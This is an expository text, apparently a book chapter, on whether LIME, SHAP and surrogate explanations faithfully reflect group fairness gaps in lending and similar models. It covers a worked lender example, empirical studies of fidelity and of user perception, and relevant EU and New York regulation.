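Someone who has a surrogate g but no record of f's decisions can still run g on a list of applicants and compute a positive-rate gap. That gap describes f only if g treats the two groups as f does, which high fidelity does not guarantee. A surrogate of the example lender can agree with it on 96.5% of applicants and still show no gap.

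### Fairness mismatch

Dai and colleagues want an explanation neither to make a fair model look unfair nor to make an unfair one look harmless. In their definition, a surrogate preserves group fairness if

|M(f) − M(g)| ≤ ε,

where M is a fairness measure such as the positive-rate gap and ε is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The quantity on the left is the fairness mismatch. Because M depends on averages over whole groups, g's errors on individual applicants can cancel out or accumulate.

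They also propose a counterfactual version, which concerns one applicant at a time. Let x′ be the application x with only the group changed. The explanation should then change by about as much as the model's output does:

(explanation of x) − (explanation of x′) ≈ f(x) − f(x′).

Dai and colleagues do not specify how to measure a change between two explanations. The simplest choice is to compare the surrogate's outputs for the two applications.

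### Copying the example lender

Take the example lender's applicants as they are, 73% in group A and 27% in group B, and fit a linear g by ordinary least squares, with no kernel and no penalty. The surrogate approves anyone for whom g is above 0.5. If g may use only the score, the best fit is

g = −0.269 + 0.1484 × score,

which passes 0.5 at a score of 5.18. If g may also use group membership, the slope stays the same and being in A adds 0.10.

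| | Lender | Surrogate on score | Surrogate on score and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for A | 5 | 5.18 | 5.00 |
| Cut-off for B | 6 | 5.18 | 5.67 |
| Share of A approved | 50% | 48.2% | 50% |
| Share of B approved | 40% | 48.2% | 43.3% |
| Gap in decisions (points) | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Gap in mean outputs (points) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Decisions copied correctly | | 96.5% | 99.1% |

The surrogate on score alone wrongly refuses 1.8% of A and wrongly approves 8.2% of B. Its cut-off is closer to A's because A has nearly three times as many members. When Dai and colleagues ran LIME on their own two-threshold model, the boundary it learned was also much closer to the majority's cut-off. With groups of equal size, they expect a boundary at about 5.5, which is wrong for both groups. They suggest that a richer class of surrogates, such as shallow decision trees, may solve the problem. A shallow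 tree would solve it for this lender, but only if the tree is allowed to split on group.

Adding group to the linear surrogate restores the gap in mean outputs exactly, and this is not a coincidence. Least squares chooses each coefficient so that a small change in it would not reduce the error, which gives one condition (a "normal equation") per coefficient. Two of them are

Σ over everyone (f − g) = 0, from the constant,

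Σ over group A (f − g) = 0, from the group term.

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the errors in B also add up to zero. So g has the same average as f within each group, however badly it fits individual applicants.

The normal equations do not cover the decisions the analyst gets by applying a cut-off. The surrogate adds 0.10 for being in A and 0.148 for each point of score, so its cut-offs for the two groups are 0.10 / 0.148 = 0.67 points apart instead of 1. Each point of score contains a tenth of each group, so the gap in decisions is 6.7 percentage points.

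The same surrogate does less well on the counterfactual version. Moving an applicant from B to A raises the surrogate's output by 0.10, whatever her score. The lender's output rises by 1 if her score is between 5 and 6 and otherwise does not change. The surrogate is therefore right about the average change but wrong about each applicant's. Its decisions are closer to the lender's, and respond to a change of group in the same way except at scores between 5.67 and 6.

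### How LIME's settings break the match

The mean outputs are guaranteed to match exactly only when the surrogate includes a group term, is fitted without a penalty, and is fitted to the same applicants used to measure the gap. LIME can violate all three conditions.

If the analyst allows only one component (K = 1), LIME normally keeps the score and drops group, because the score explains far more of the lender's decisions. The gap then disappears from the surrogate, although nobody tried to hide it.

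LIME's regression also usually includes a ridge penalty, which shrinks the local weights by adding their squares to the loss. With 1,000 equally weighted applicants and a penalty of strength 1, the gap in mean outputs falls only from 10 points to 9.95. But if a kernel gives every applicant a weight of 0.01, the same penalty reduces the gap to 6.6 points, because the errors now count for less relative to the penalty.

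Kernel weights have a larger effect when they select a particular neighbourhood, because the normal equations then balance the errors over that neighbourhood rather than over the population. The surrogate fitted earlier to scores between 4.5 and 6.5 gave group membership a local weight of 0.50. That is correct within the window, where the lender approves 75% of A and 25% of B. When the surrogate is applied to all applicants, the two groups' mean outputs differ by 50 points, five times the true gap. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it approves members of A with scores above 5.06 and members of B with scores above 5.94. The resulting gap of 8.9 points is closer to the true one than the 6.7 points from the surrogate fitted to everyone. An auditor who reports "the surrogate's gap" needs to specify whether it is a gap in outputs or in decisions, and over which people.

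### A different surrogate for every applicant

LIME fits a new g for each applicant, so, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, there is no single surrogate on which to compute M. They suggest computing the mismatch separately on the artificial cases around each applicant. This works only for demographic parity, because the artificial cases have no true labels.

The gap within a neighbourhood can also differ from the gap across all applicants. With a window of one point on either side, the lender's own gap is 50 points around an applicant who scores 5.5 and zero around one who scores 2, but 10 points across all applicants. A surrogate could match f in both neighbourhoods, and neither explanation would show the overall gap.

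The alternative is to use each surrogate only for the applicant it was fitted to, then compute M from the collected outputs. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. For the example lender, if each applicant's surrogate uses score and group and is fitted to scores within half a point of hers, the surrogates together reproduce every decision, so the mismatch is zero. But there is a separate linear model for each applicant, and each applicant sees only her own. SHAP always matches f on the case it explains, so it passes this test by construction, even if no one could infer the gap from its explanations.

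### The mismatch as a difference in errors

Balagopalan and colleagues prove an identity that connects the mismatch to the surrogate's errors:

gap of g − gap of f = (average of g − f in A) − (average of g − f in B).

The proof is to write g as f plus an error and average within each group. Balagopalan and colleagues state the result for surrogates trained to imitate f closely, but the algebra holds for any g. When they checked it on fitted trees, the two sides had a correlation of 1, as the algebra guarantees. For the lender's surrogate, which uses only the score, the average error in decisions is −1.8 points in A and +8.2 in B. The difference is −10 points, so the surrogate shows none of the model's gap between the groups.

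This identity uses the signs of the errors, which the usual measures of fidelity ignore. A surrogate that approves everyone above 5.5 copies 95% of the decisions in each group, so its fidelity is equal across the groups. But its errors are all wrongful refusals in A and all wrongful approvals in B, so it shows no gap. A surrogate can also have unequal fidelity but no mismatch. The one described earlier, which approves members of A above 5 and members of B below 4, is right about everyone in A but only 20% of B.

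*What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a 2022 survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues, calls equal explanation quality across groups "homogeneity" and states that assessing a model's fairness requires an explanation that is equally faithful to every group. The cut-off of 5.5 shows that equal faithfulness is not enough to assess fairness.

High fidelity within each group limits how far a surrogate can misstate the gap in decisions between two groups. The error is at most the sum of the surrogate's error rates in the two groups, so a surrogate that copies 99% of decisions in each group can misstate the gap by at most two percentage points. High overall fidelity limits the error much less. If a group makes up 5% of the applicants, a surrogate can copy 95% of all decisions and be wrong about every member of that group.

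### An audit of four methods

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how fidelity differs between groups. They used four data sets: the Adult census data, grouped by sex; records of intensive-care patients (to predict deaths), also grouped by sex; records of American law students (to predict who passes the bar exam), split into five racial groups; and records of criminal defendants (to predict reoffending), split into two racial groups. On each data set they trained a logistic regression and a neural network without the protected attribute. They then explained both models with two local methods, LIME and SHAP, and two global surrogates, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per feature.

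They report two fidelity gaps: how far the worst-explained group falls below the average, and the average difference between pairs of groups. For LIME, they scored each surrogate on the applicant it explains, not on the artificial cases.

The largest shortfall came from LIME with the neural network for law students, where fidelity for the worst-explained racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average. On Adult, LIME copied the neural network's decisions correctly 20.6 points more often for one sex than for the other. Every surrogate's average fidelity was above 85%, so reporting only the average would have hidden these differences. When the black box was a logistic regression, LIME's fidelity differed between groups by at most 2.4 points, perhaps because a linear surrogate suits a nearly linear model.

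The audit also included the difference in average signed error, which by the identity is the fairness mismatch. For the neural networks, in percentage points:

| Data set | LIME, difference in accuracy | LIME, difference in signed error | Tree, difference in accuracy | Tree, difference in signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Law students | 12.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
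| Patients | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Defendants | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Adult has the largest difference in accuracy, 20.6, but one of the smallest mismatches, 0.8. The black boxes on that data set had positive-rate gaps of 16 to 17 points, so an error that small would hardly matter. The caution from the example lender still applies, because LIME's signed errors compare average outputs with average probabilities, while the accuracy figures compare decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. An auditor who applied that cut-off to LIME's outputs on Adult could get a very different gap.

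Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gaps in SHAP's explanations when it used all the features. Gaps appeared when they shortened the explanations, and LIME's gaps also grew as they limited it to fewer features. People can read only short explanations, so tests of full-length ones probably understate the problem.

### What robust training repaired

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by changing how they fitted the surrogates. For LIME they used Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels. It fits the linear surrogate once, finds the samples that the surrogate gets wrong, adds extra copies of them and fits again. When the black box was a neural network, the gaps in AUC shrank on three of the four data sets, but not on the one about defendants. Gaps of one or two points remained. Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the lenient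 10% level.

For the decision tree, they duplicated members of the smaller groups until every group had equal numbers in the surrogate's training data. This had little effect on most data sets, and it substantially increased the gap for the patients when the black box was a logistic regression. If small numbers were the main cause, balancing the groups should have helped more. The worst-explained group was also not always the smallest.

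To make the law-student network fairer, Balagopalan and colleagues retrained it against an adversary trained to infer race from its predictions. This reduced the network's positive-rate gap from 14 points to 9. The tree's accuracy gap between groups then fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its AUC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When they reduced the network's positive-rate gap to around one point, the network predicted that over 99% of the students would pass. A surrogate can copy such a model almost perfectly for every group by predicting that every student will pass.

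They also simulated law school admissions, with an officer who sees the model's prediction and an explanation whose fidelity differs between men and women. As the gap in fidelity grew, so did the gap in the officer's accuracy between the sexes. They estimate over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to American law schools each year, but this figure is only illustrative because the officer's responses to explanations came from user studies of a different task.

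Subhash and colleagues treat equal fidelity across groups and high overall fidelity as competing aims. Balagopalan and colleagues also expect a trade-off, though their robust surrogates lost no significant overall fidelity. Where there is a trade-off, they suggest maximising fidelity for the worst-explained group. This is better than making fidelity equal by explaining every group badly, but a surrogate chosen this way can still fail to reproduce the model's gap between groups, as the surrogate with the cut-off of 5.5 does.

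### Training a surrogate to match the gap

Dai and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, which is to add the mismatch to LIME's objective:

ξ_fair(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + λ₁ Ω(g) + λ₂ ψ(f, g) ].

Here ψ is the fairness mismatch, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight complexity and mismatch relative to fidelity. Dai and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS, with a three-layer neural network as the black box and the positive-rate gap as the fairness measure. They plotted the average mismatch for ordinary LIME and the penalised version across different numbers of perturbed samples. They call the results promising but present the method as a provocation rather than a finished proposal.

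The test is weak evidence for the method because it scored the surrogates on the same quantity that the penalty was meant to reduce. Dai and colleagues did not report how the penalty affected fidelity or which features' weights it changed. Readers see those weights in the explanation, and they can be wrong, as in the lender example.

Suppose the analyst has no data on group and fits a global surrogate that uses score and postcode. The lender ignores postcode, but 80% of A and 30% of B live in postcode P, and within each group scores are unrelated to address. Ordinary least squares gives living in P a weight of 0.04, because postcode carries some information about group, and the gap in mean outputs is 2.2 points. When the penalty is added, with mean squared error as the loss, any λ₂ above about 0.14 raises the weight of postcode to 0.20 and makes the gap exactly 10 points. R² falls only from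 0.74 to 0.72.

This surrogate passes both of the usual checks, since its fidelity has hardly changed and its mismatch is zero, but it attributes the whole gap to postcode, which the lender does not use. Someone using it to remove the unfairness would look for a postcode rule that does not exist.

The penalty works better when the surrogate may use group. The surrogate on score and group already had the right gap in mean outputs, but the gap in its decisions was only 6.7 percentage points instead of 10. A penalty on the mismatch in decisions would raise the weight of group from 0.10 to about 0.15. The cut-offs would become 4.91 and 5.91, a full point apart as they should be. The surrogate's decisions would then differ from the model's for 0.9% of each group, instead of 3.3% of B and nobody in A.

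A surrogate tuned to match the gap can explain it if G contains the features that produce the gap. Otherwise the tuning may attribute the gap to whatever correlated feature is available. The mismatch is zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Resubmitting some applications with a different postcode would distinguish them, since the lender's decisions would not change. The mismatch is therefore more useful for checking a surrogate fitted without it than as a target for fitting one. Even this check requires a lot of access to f, and Dai and colleagues think it suits a developer choosing an explanation method better than an auditor examining a particular explanation.

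### Causes of unequal fidelity

Balagopalan and colleagues showed that fidelity gaps exist but left their causes largely unexplained. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues looked for causes in the data and the black box. They simulated data for 20,000 people with a known causal structure, trained logistic regressions and neural networks with and without group membership as an input, and explained the models with LIME. Then they changed one property of the data at a time.

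Two of the changes had large effects. In one, the training data lacked members of the disadvantaged group with low values of an important feature, but the test data included them (covariate shift). In the other, the relation between that feature and the outcome differed between the groups (concept shift). The table shows the difference in LIME's fidelity between the groups, in percentage points.

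| Condition | Neural network without group | Neural network with group | Logistic regression without group | Logistic regression with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data cover the group's full range | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Training data cover 20% of the range | 0.84 | 4.46 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Moderate concept shift | 3.70 | 1.47 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High concept shift | 27.63 | 5.92 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

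The fidelity gap of 27.63 may arise because the neural network learns a different rule for each group. It can do this without receiving the group as an input, since a person's group can almost be inferred from the other features in the concept-shift simulation. Learning two rules makes f strongly curved, and a linear surrogate can fit f less well where one group is concentrated. A logistic regression cannot learn the two rules, so LIME copies it well for everybody. Its fidelity gap is low even though it predicts one group's outcomes less accurately, so a low gap does not show that a model is good.

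The size of the disadvantaged group mattered much less. Mhasawade and colleagues varied its share of the training data from 5% to 50%, and the difference in fidelity never exceeded 1.6 points. When the model did not receive group membership as an input, the difference stayed at about 0.2 points. This agrees with Balagopalan and colleagues' poor results from rebalancing. Leaving out a feature that directly affects the outcome raised the neural network's difference from 0.09 to 1.55 points when the effect was strong.

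Several of these effects were reversed on the Adult data. Mhasawade and colleagues found that hours worked relate to income differently for men and women, which is a concept shift. In the simulation, giving the neural network group membership as an input had greatly reduced the fidelity gap under concept shift. On Adult, giving it sex as an input increased the gap from 6.7 points to 7.8. Leaving out nationality reduced the gap from 8.3 points to 7.0, though omitting a relevant feature had increased it in the simulation. When the network used sex, training data that covered more of the men's range of hours increased the fidelity gap instead of reducing it.

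Mhasawade and colleagues attribute the differences to non-linear relations in the real data and to men's incomes being harder to predict. The black boxes' accuracy differed by at least 13 points between the sexes on Adult, but by less than 0.2 points between the simulated groups. The simulation therefore shows that concept shift can cause a large fidelity gap, but not how to predict from a real data set's properties which group LIME will explain worse. Mhasawade and colleagues call for benchmark data sets with known causal structures, which would help relate the simulated results to real data.

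### Unequal stability

An explanation can also be unequal in how much it changes when the input changes slightly. GESD (Group-level Explanation Stability Disparity), the 2026 measure from Popoola and Sheppard introduced earlier, works as follows:

1. Explain a case x with both LIME and SHAP, and average the two sets of weights.
2. Add a little random noise to x, replace some features with a reference value such as the average, and explain the result in the same way.
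3. Add up the absolute differences between the old and new weights, and average this total over many perturbations to get Δ(x).
4. Convert it to a stability score, S(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x)), which is 1 if the explanation never changes.
5. Average S within each group. With two groups, GESD is the absolute difference between the averages.

If Δ averaged exactly 0.25 for every member of A and 1 for every member of B, the stability scores would be 0.8 and 0.5, and GESD would be 0.3. Popoola and Sheppard found much smaller values, from 0.002 to 0.07, across four data sets and four ways of training a fair model. They also trained a neural network by searching for a good compromise between accuracy, demographic parity and GESD. Its GESD was still slightly higher than that of a logistic regression trained on reweighted data on three of the data sets, and equal on the fourth.

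The results depend heavily on the explainer. Popoola and Sheppard used data about reoffending to test whether the stability of explanations differed between two groups. For the neural network, the p-values were 0.25 with SHAP alone, 0.008 with LIME alone and 0.002 with the average of both. For the reweighted logistic regression, they were 0.96, 0.01 and 0.27. They conclude that combining explainers helps to reveal disparities that one of them misses. Averaging did this for the neural network, but for the logistic regression it hid the difference found with LIME. LIME's weights also vary between runs on an unchanged input, so part of any instability may come from LIME's sampling rather than from the model.

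Stable explanations can also be unfaithful to the model. The linear surrogate that approximates the example lender using only score has the same weights for every applicant, so its explanations never change. If its weights replaced the LIME and SHAP weights, the stability score would be 1 in both groups and the GESD would be zero, even though the surrogate misses the lender's entire 10-point gap.

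### Can anyone identify the fairness of explanations?

In their 2026 survey of the field, Popoola and Sheppard argue that no amount of querying can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They define an explanation method as fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations is the same in every group:

P(explanation | relevant features, group A) = P(explanation | relevant features, group B).

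The relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies.

Popoola and Sheppard argue in a proof sketch that explanation methods limited to querying a model can never certify that a process is fair. They consider a model that treats real applicants unfairly but behaves fairly on the artificial cases that an explanation method submits. The method would produce the same explanations for this model as for a fair one.

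The conclusion is sound if the auditor's queries differ recognisably from real applications. It is weaker if the auditor also submits real applications, because the model would have to answer those as it does in use. The argument also needs a definition that refers to the model's actual reasoning. The current one depends only on a model's explanations, so two models with identical explanations for every person must be classified the same way.

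Popoola and Sheppard's causal version applies even without deception. To assess the fairness of explanations, an analyst compares the explanation a person gets with the one she would have got in the other group, but the data contain each person in only one group. The analyst must therefore construct the missing case, match the person with somebody similar in the other group, or assume a causal model of how group membership affects the other features.

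Some comparisons avoid this problem. If f takes group as an input, anyone can change that input and query f again to measure how f responds. Computing the fairness mismatch doesn't require causal assumptions either, only the outputs of f and g on the same applicants. The analyst makes causal assumptions when deciding which features are relevant and which are proxies.

If a lender approves everyone in postcode P and refuses everyone else, whether the explanations are fair depends on whether the analyst treats postcode as a relevant feature or as a proxy for group. If postcode is a relevant feature, the analyst compares people in the same postcode, who get identical explanations whatever their group, so the explanations are fair. If postcode is a proxy, the analyst compares the groups as a whole. Postcode counts in favour of 80% of A and only 30% of B, so the explanations are unfair. The model,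 the applicants and the explanations are the same in both cases, and querying the model further would not settle which comparison is right.

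## What users and auditors conclude from these explanations

An analyst who fits a surrogate can compare it with the model, but a refused applicant, or a loan officer who sees a recommendation beside a bar chart, usually has only the explanation. Researchers have tested how such readers respond, using three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Perceived fairness is how fair people consider the model. Detection is whether they notice a real bias, so testing it requires a model that the researchers know to be biased. The fairness of final decisions depends on how people use the model's advice, and researchers can measure it with the same gaps and ratios they use for a classifier.

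### How fair a model seems

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed 160 crowd workers predictions about whether defendants would reoffend and asked how fair the predictions were. They compared four kinds of automatically generated explanation. One listed the influence of each feature on the model, and another gave statistics for people in the defendant's demographic groups. A third described similar past cases, and the fourth stated which changes to the defendant's details would have changed the prediction.

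Explanations of the whole model made people more confident that it was fair, while explanations of single cases were better at exposing unequal treatment of similar defendants. People's prior views about algorithms also affected how they reacted to each kind of explanation. LIME's bar chart looks like the list of influences used to explain a whole model but covers only one case, so it isn't obvious which result applies to it.

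Explanations may improve perceived fairness simply by making people feel informed. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 267 participants in a loan scenario. Explanations improved their perceptions of informational fairness, meaning how well an organisation informs people about a decision. Being able to contest the decision improved how fair they found the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either perception.

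Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, cite an experiment in which explanations made a model seem fairer even when the scenario presented it as unfair. In another experiment, people who received an unfavourable decision tended to call it unfair whatever the explanation. Deck and colleagues think explanations should aim for appropriate perceptions, which are positive only when the system is fair.

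*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether extra material could make a biased model seem fair and useful. Each of the 83 participants saw a basic explanation, the same explanation with accuracy statistics, or a version with still more material. According to the paper's title, the additions led to unjustified support for the model. Each group had fewer than 30 people, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

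### Identical advice, different highlighted words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used LIME to test what users conclude from explanations. Their 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for every correct answer. All participants saw the same AI recommendations.

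The researchers trained two logistic regressions. One used words typical of the two occupations, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband", "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed. LIME highlighted the occupation model's important words for a third of the participants and the gender model's for another third. The rest saw no highlighting. The recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

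| | No highlighting | Occupation words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors called teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |
| Gender gap in teachers called professors | 19.0 points | wider | narrower |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants' fairness ratings differed by a full point between two models that gave identical advice and therefore had identical error gaps. These ratings are defensible as judgements of process fairness, since one model did rely on gendered words, but as judgements of outcomes they were wrong about at least one model.

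Following every recommendation would have produced gaps of 75 points, because the system mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the three men professors, and the reverse for teachers. Participants who saw no explanation reduced the gaps to about 19 points. Gendered highlighting halved one of these remaining gaps because it made participants more willing to override the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher, and led them to mistake more men professors for teachers. It did not help them recognise errors. If the system's errors had gone against the stereotype, the same behaviour could have widened the gap.

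Participants overrode a model more often the less fair they thought it was, from 31% of recommendations among those who thought it fairest to 52% among those who thought it least fair. But the ratio of correct to mistaken overrides stayed the same. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the McCombs School of Business, reports 4.5 percentage points more overrides when gendered words were highlighted than with the other kind of highlighting. Better fidelity would probably not have changed this, since Schoeffer and colleagues chose logistic regressions to make the explanations faithful.

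### Gender, and colleges as a proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) compared bias based on stated gender, which is as easy to recognise as a gendered word such as "husband", with bias that works through a proxy, the applicant's college. Their 350 participants predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time, with a logistic regression's predictions as advice. The applications came from a real lending website, but the researchers added either a gender or a college to each. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, and attending one lowered an applicant's predicted chance of repaying on time. The explanation was a bar chart of each feature's contribution to the prediction.

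Each participant judged ten applications, then ten more after a disclosure about the model. In each round, the model predicted repayment for three of five men and two of five women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.67. Between the rounds, everyone learned about this gap, and some of those who saw colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women. The table gives the average effect of adding the explanation, and then of adding a disclosure for people who already had the explanation. Effects in brackets were not statistically significant.

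| What changed | Source of bias | Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | Ratio of women's to men's approval | Women's approval rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | Gender | −0.89 | −0.13 | −13 |
| Explanation added | College | (+0.11) | −0.10 | −7 |
| Gap disclosed | Gender | (−0.01) | (+0.09) | +8 |
| Gap disclosed | College | −0.43 | +0.10 | +7 |
| Gap and college associations disclosed | College | −0.66 | +0.16 | +10 |

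When the model used gender, the explanation helped people detect the bias, but they still approved fewer women than people without an explanation did. When the model used college, people with an explanation did not detect the bias and again approved fewer women. Participants' written reasons suggest why. Some participants without explanations relied on their own ideas about a college's quality. Those with explanations tended to adopt the model's view, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

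Participants' accuracy rose by about four points with the gender explanation and two with the college explanation. This does little to defend the explanations, because Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders so that women repaid less often in the data, and agreeing with the model's bias therefore improved accuracy.

Disclosing the gap helped when the bias came through colleges, but mostly by undoing the harm caused by the explanation. People with both an explanation and a disclosure made decisions no more equal than people with neither. Everyone received some disclosure before the second round, so practice may also explain part of the change, as may the fairness questions participants answered between rounds. In every condition, people working with the model made more equal decisions than the model alone, but the explanations reduced that advantage.

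Goyal and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, in which explanations again led to less fair decisions. The effect persisted after participants lost access to the model's predictions and explanations.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a different kind of explanation, which shows the model's ethnic bias relative to an external standard. Participants made parole decisions without help, with an AI system, and with the system plus this explanation. The order varied, so practice alone is less likely to account for the improvement reported in the title. The result is consistent with the benefit of disclosure in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, participants learned about the bias directly instead of inferring it from the weights of individual features.

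### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues searched for articles published from 2016 onwards that make explicit claims about how explanations affect fairness. They found 175 and sorted the claims into seven types.

| Claim | Main objections |
|---|---|
| Explanations help achieve fairness in general | The claim does not specify which kind of fairness, and a transparent model can still be unfair |
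| They let people report whether a model is fair | The weight of a sensitive feature does not establish whether outcomes are equal |
| They reveal the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about causes and about what counts as unfair |
| They help people reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups can make a model worse for a minority |
| They inform human judgement of fairness | They can mislead, and researchers dispute their value to auditors and affected people |
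| They improve perceptions of fairness | The evidence is mixed, and a better impression of an unfair model is harmful |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | There is little evidence, and LIME and SHAP do not provide the cues that people need |

One claim is that people can use explanations to report on fairness. LimeOut's test, for example, treats heavy reliance on a sensitive feature as unfair. Deck and colleagues reply that low reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes. The model that decides on postcode shows that it is not sufficient, since the model gives group zero weight but still has a 50-point gap in outcomes between groups.

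A model's reliance on group membership may not always be wrong. If richer students can pay for training and retake an admissions test, the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that includes group membership can account for this, while a model without it would apply the majority's pattern to everyone. Calling any use of group membership unfair assumes that differences between groups come from personal choices rather than structural disadvantage, an assumption few of the articles defend.

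The best-supported claim is that explanations make people feel better informed. Deck and colleagues find some evidence for this, but mostly inconclusive results for perceptions of the procedure and the outcome. They also think explanations can help people consider whether a model relies on legitimate features, although an explanation cannot determine which features are legitimate.

The survey is stronger evidence that claims about explanations are unsupported than that explanations do not work. It collected claims researchers had made, mostly up to September 2022, but did not test them. It also isn't independent of the experiment with biographies, because Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl are three of its four authors. But Goyal and colleagues, a separate team, found the same weakness when people had to act on what they saw.

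### What the law requires

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk.

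Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so the date from which a refused borrower can rely on it also depends on when those rules take effect.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22 in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that neither a complex formula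 nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A local surrogate can suggest which changes to try, but only querying the model shows whether they would have changed the result. A surrogate that is wrong about the applicant's case would presumably not meet the requirement to describe what the company actually did.

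New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, concerns groups instead. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit reports selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the ratio of each rate to that of the most selected category. If the example lender were an employer, the audit would report rates of 50% and 40% and ratios of 1 and 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to explain a low one.

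Neither European provision requires reasons for a difference between groups. The AI Act comes closer in Article 10, which requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency requires reasons for a gap between groups, but only in wages. If average pay for men and women in the same category of workers differs by at least 5%, and the employer neither justifies the difference nor corrects it within six months, the employer must assess the reasons with workers' representatives. A bank that followed the same procedure for its approval rates would need something like the methods for dividing or locating a gap.

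### Measuring the gap on the model

People can design an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. An auditor should therefore also measure the fairness gap directly, using the model's decisions and the applicants' groups. This is worthwhile even when everyone is honest, because a surrogate's fidelity can differ between groups. The direct measurement does not use a surrogate, so errors in the surrogate cannot affect it.

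The measured gap is also subject to sampling error. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the gap in the example lender's approval rates for future applicants from a random sample of 1,000 past ones, 730 in group A and 270 in group B. If the approval rates in the sample are 50% and 40%, the estimated gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about seven points. The auditor could be fairly confident that the gap exists, but not that it is larger than about three points. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, the margin falls to about two points.

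Group membership may also be missing from the records. The loan data that Goyal and colleagues used did not include gender, which American lenders are not allowed to consider in loan decisions, so the researchers had to invent it. An auditor of a real lender would have to get this information from applicants or estimate it, and errors in the estimates would distort the measured gap between groups.

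A model's actual decisions are safer evidence than its answers to an auditor's queries, because the model's owner could falsify those answers. Ajarra and Basu adapted their bias probes for owners who falsify some answers, but the adapted version works only if the chance of falsification is below one half.

A measured gap is also useful to the people who work with the model. Goyal and colleagues had to calculate the gap from the model's decisions before they could disclose it to participants, because the bar charts did not show it.
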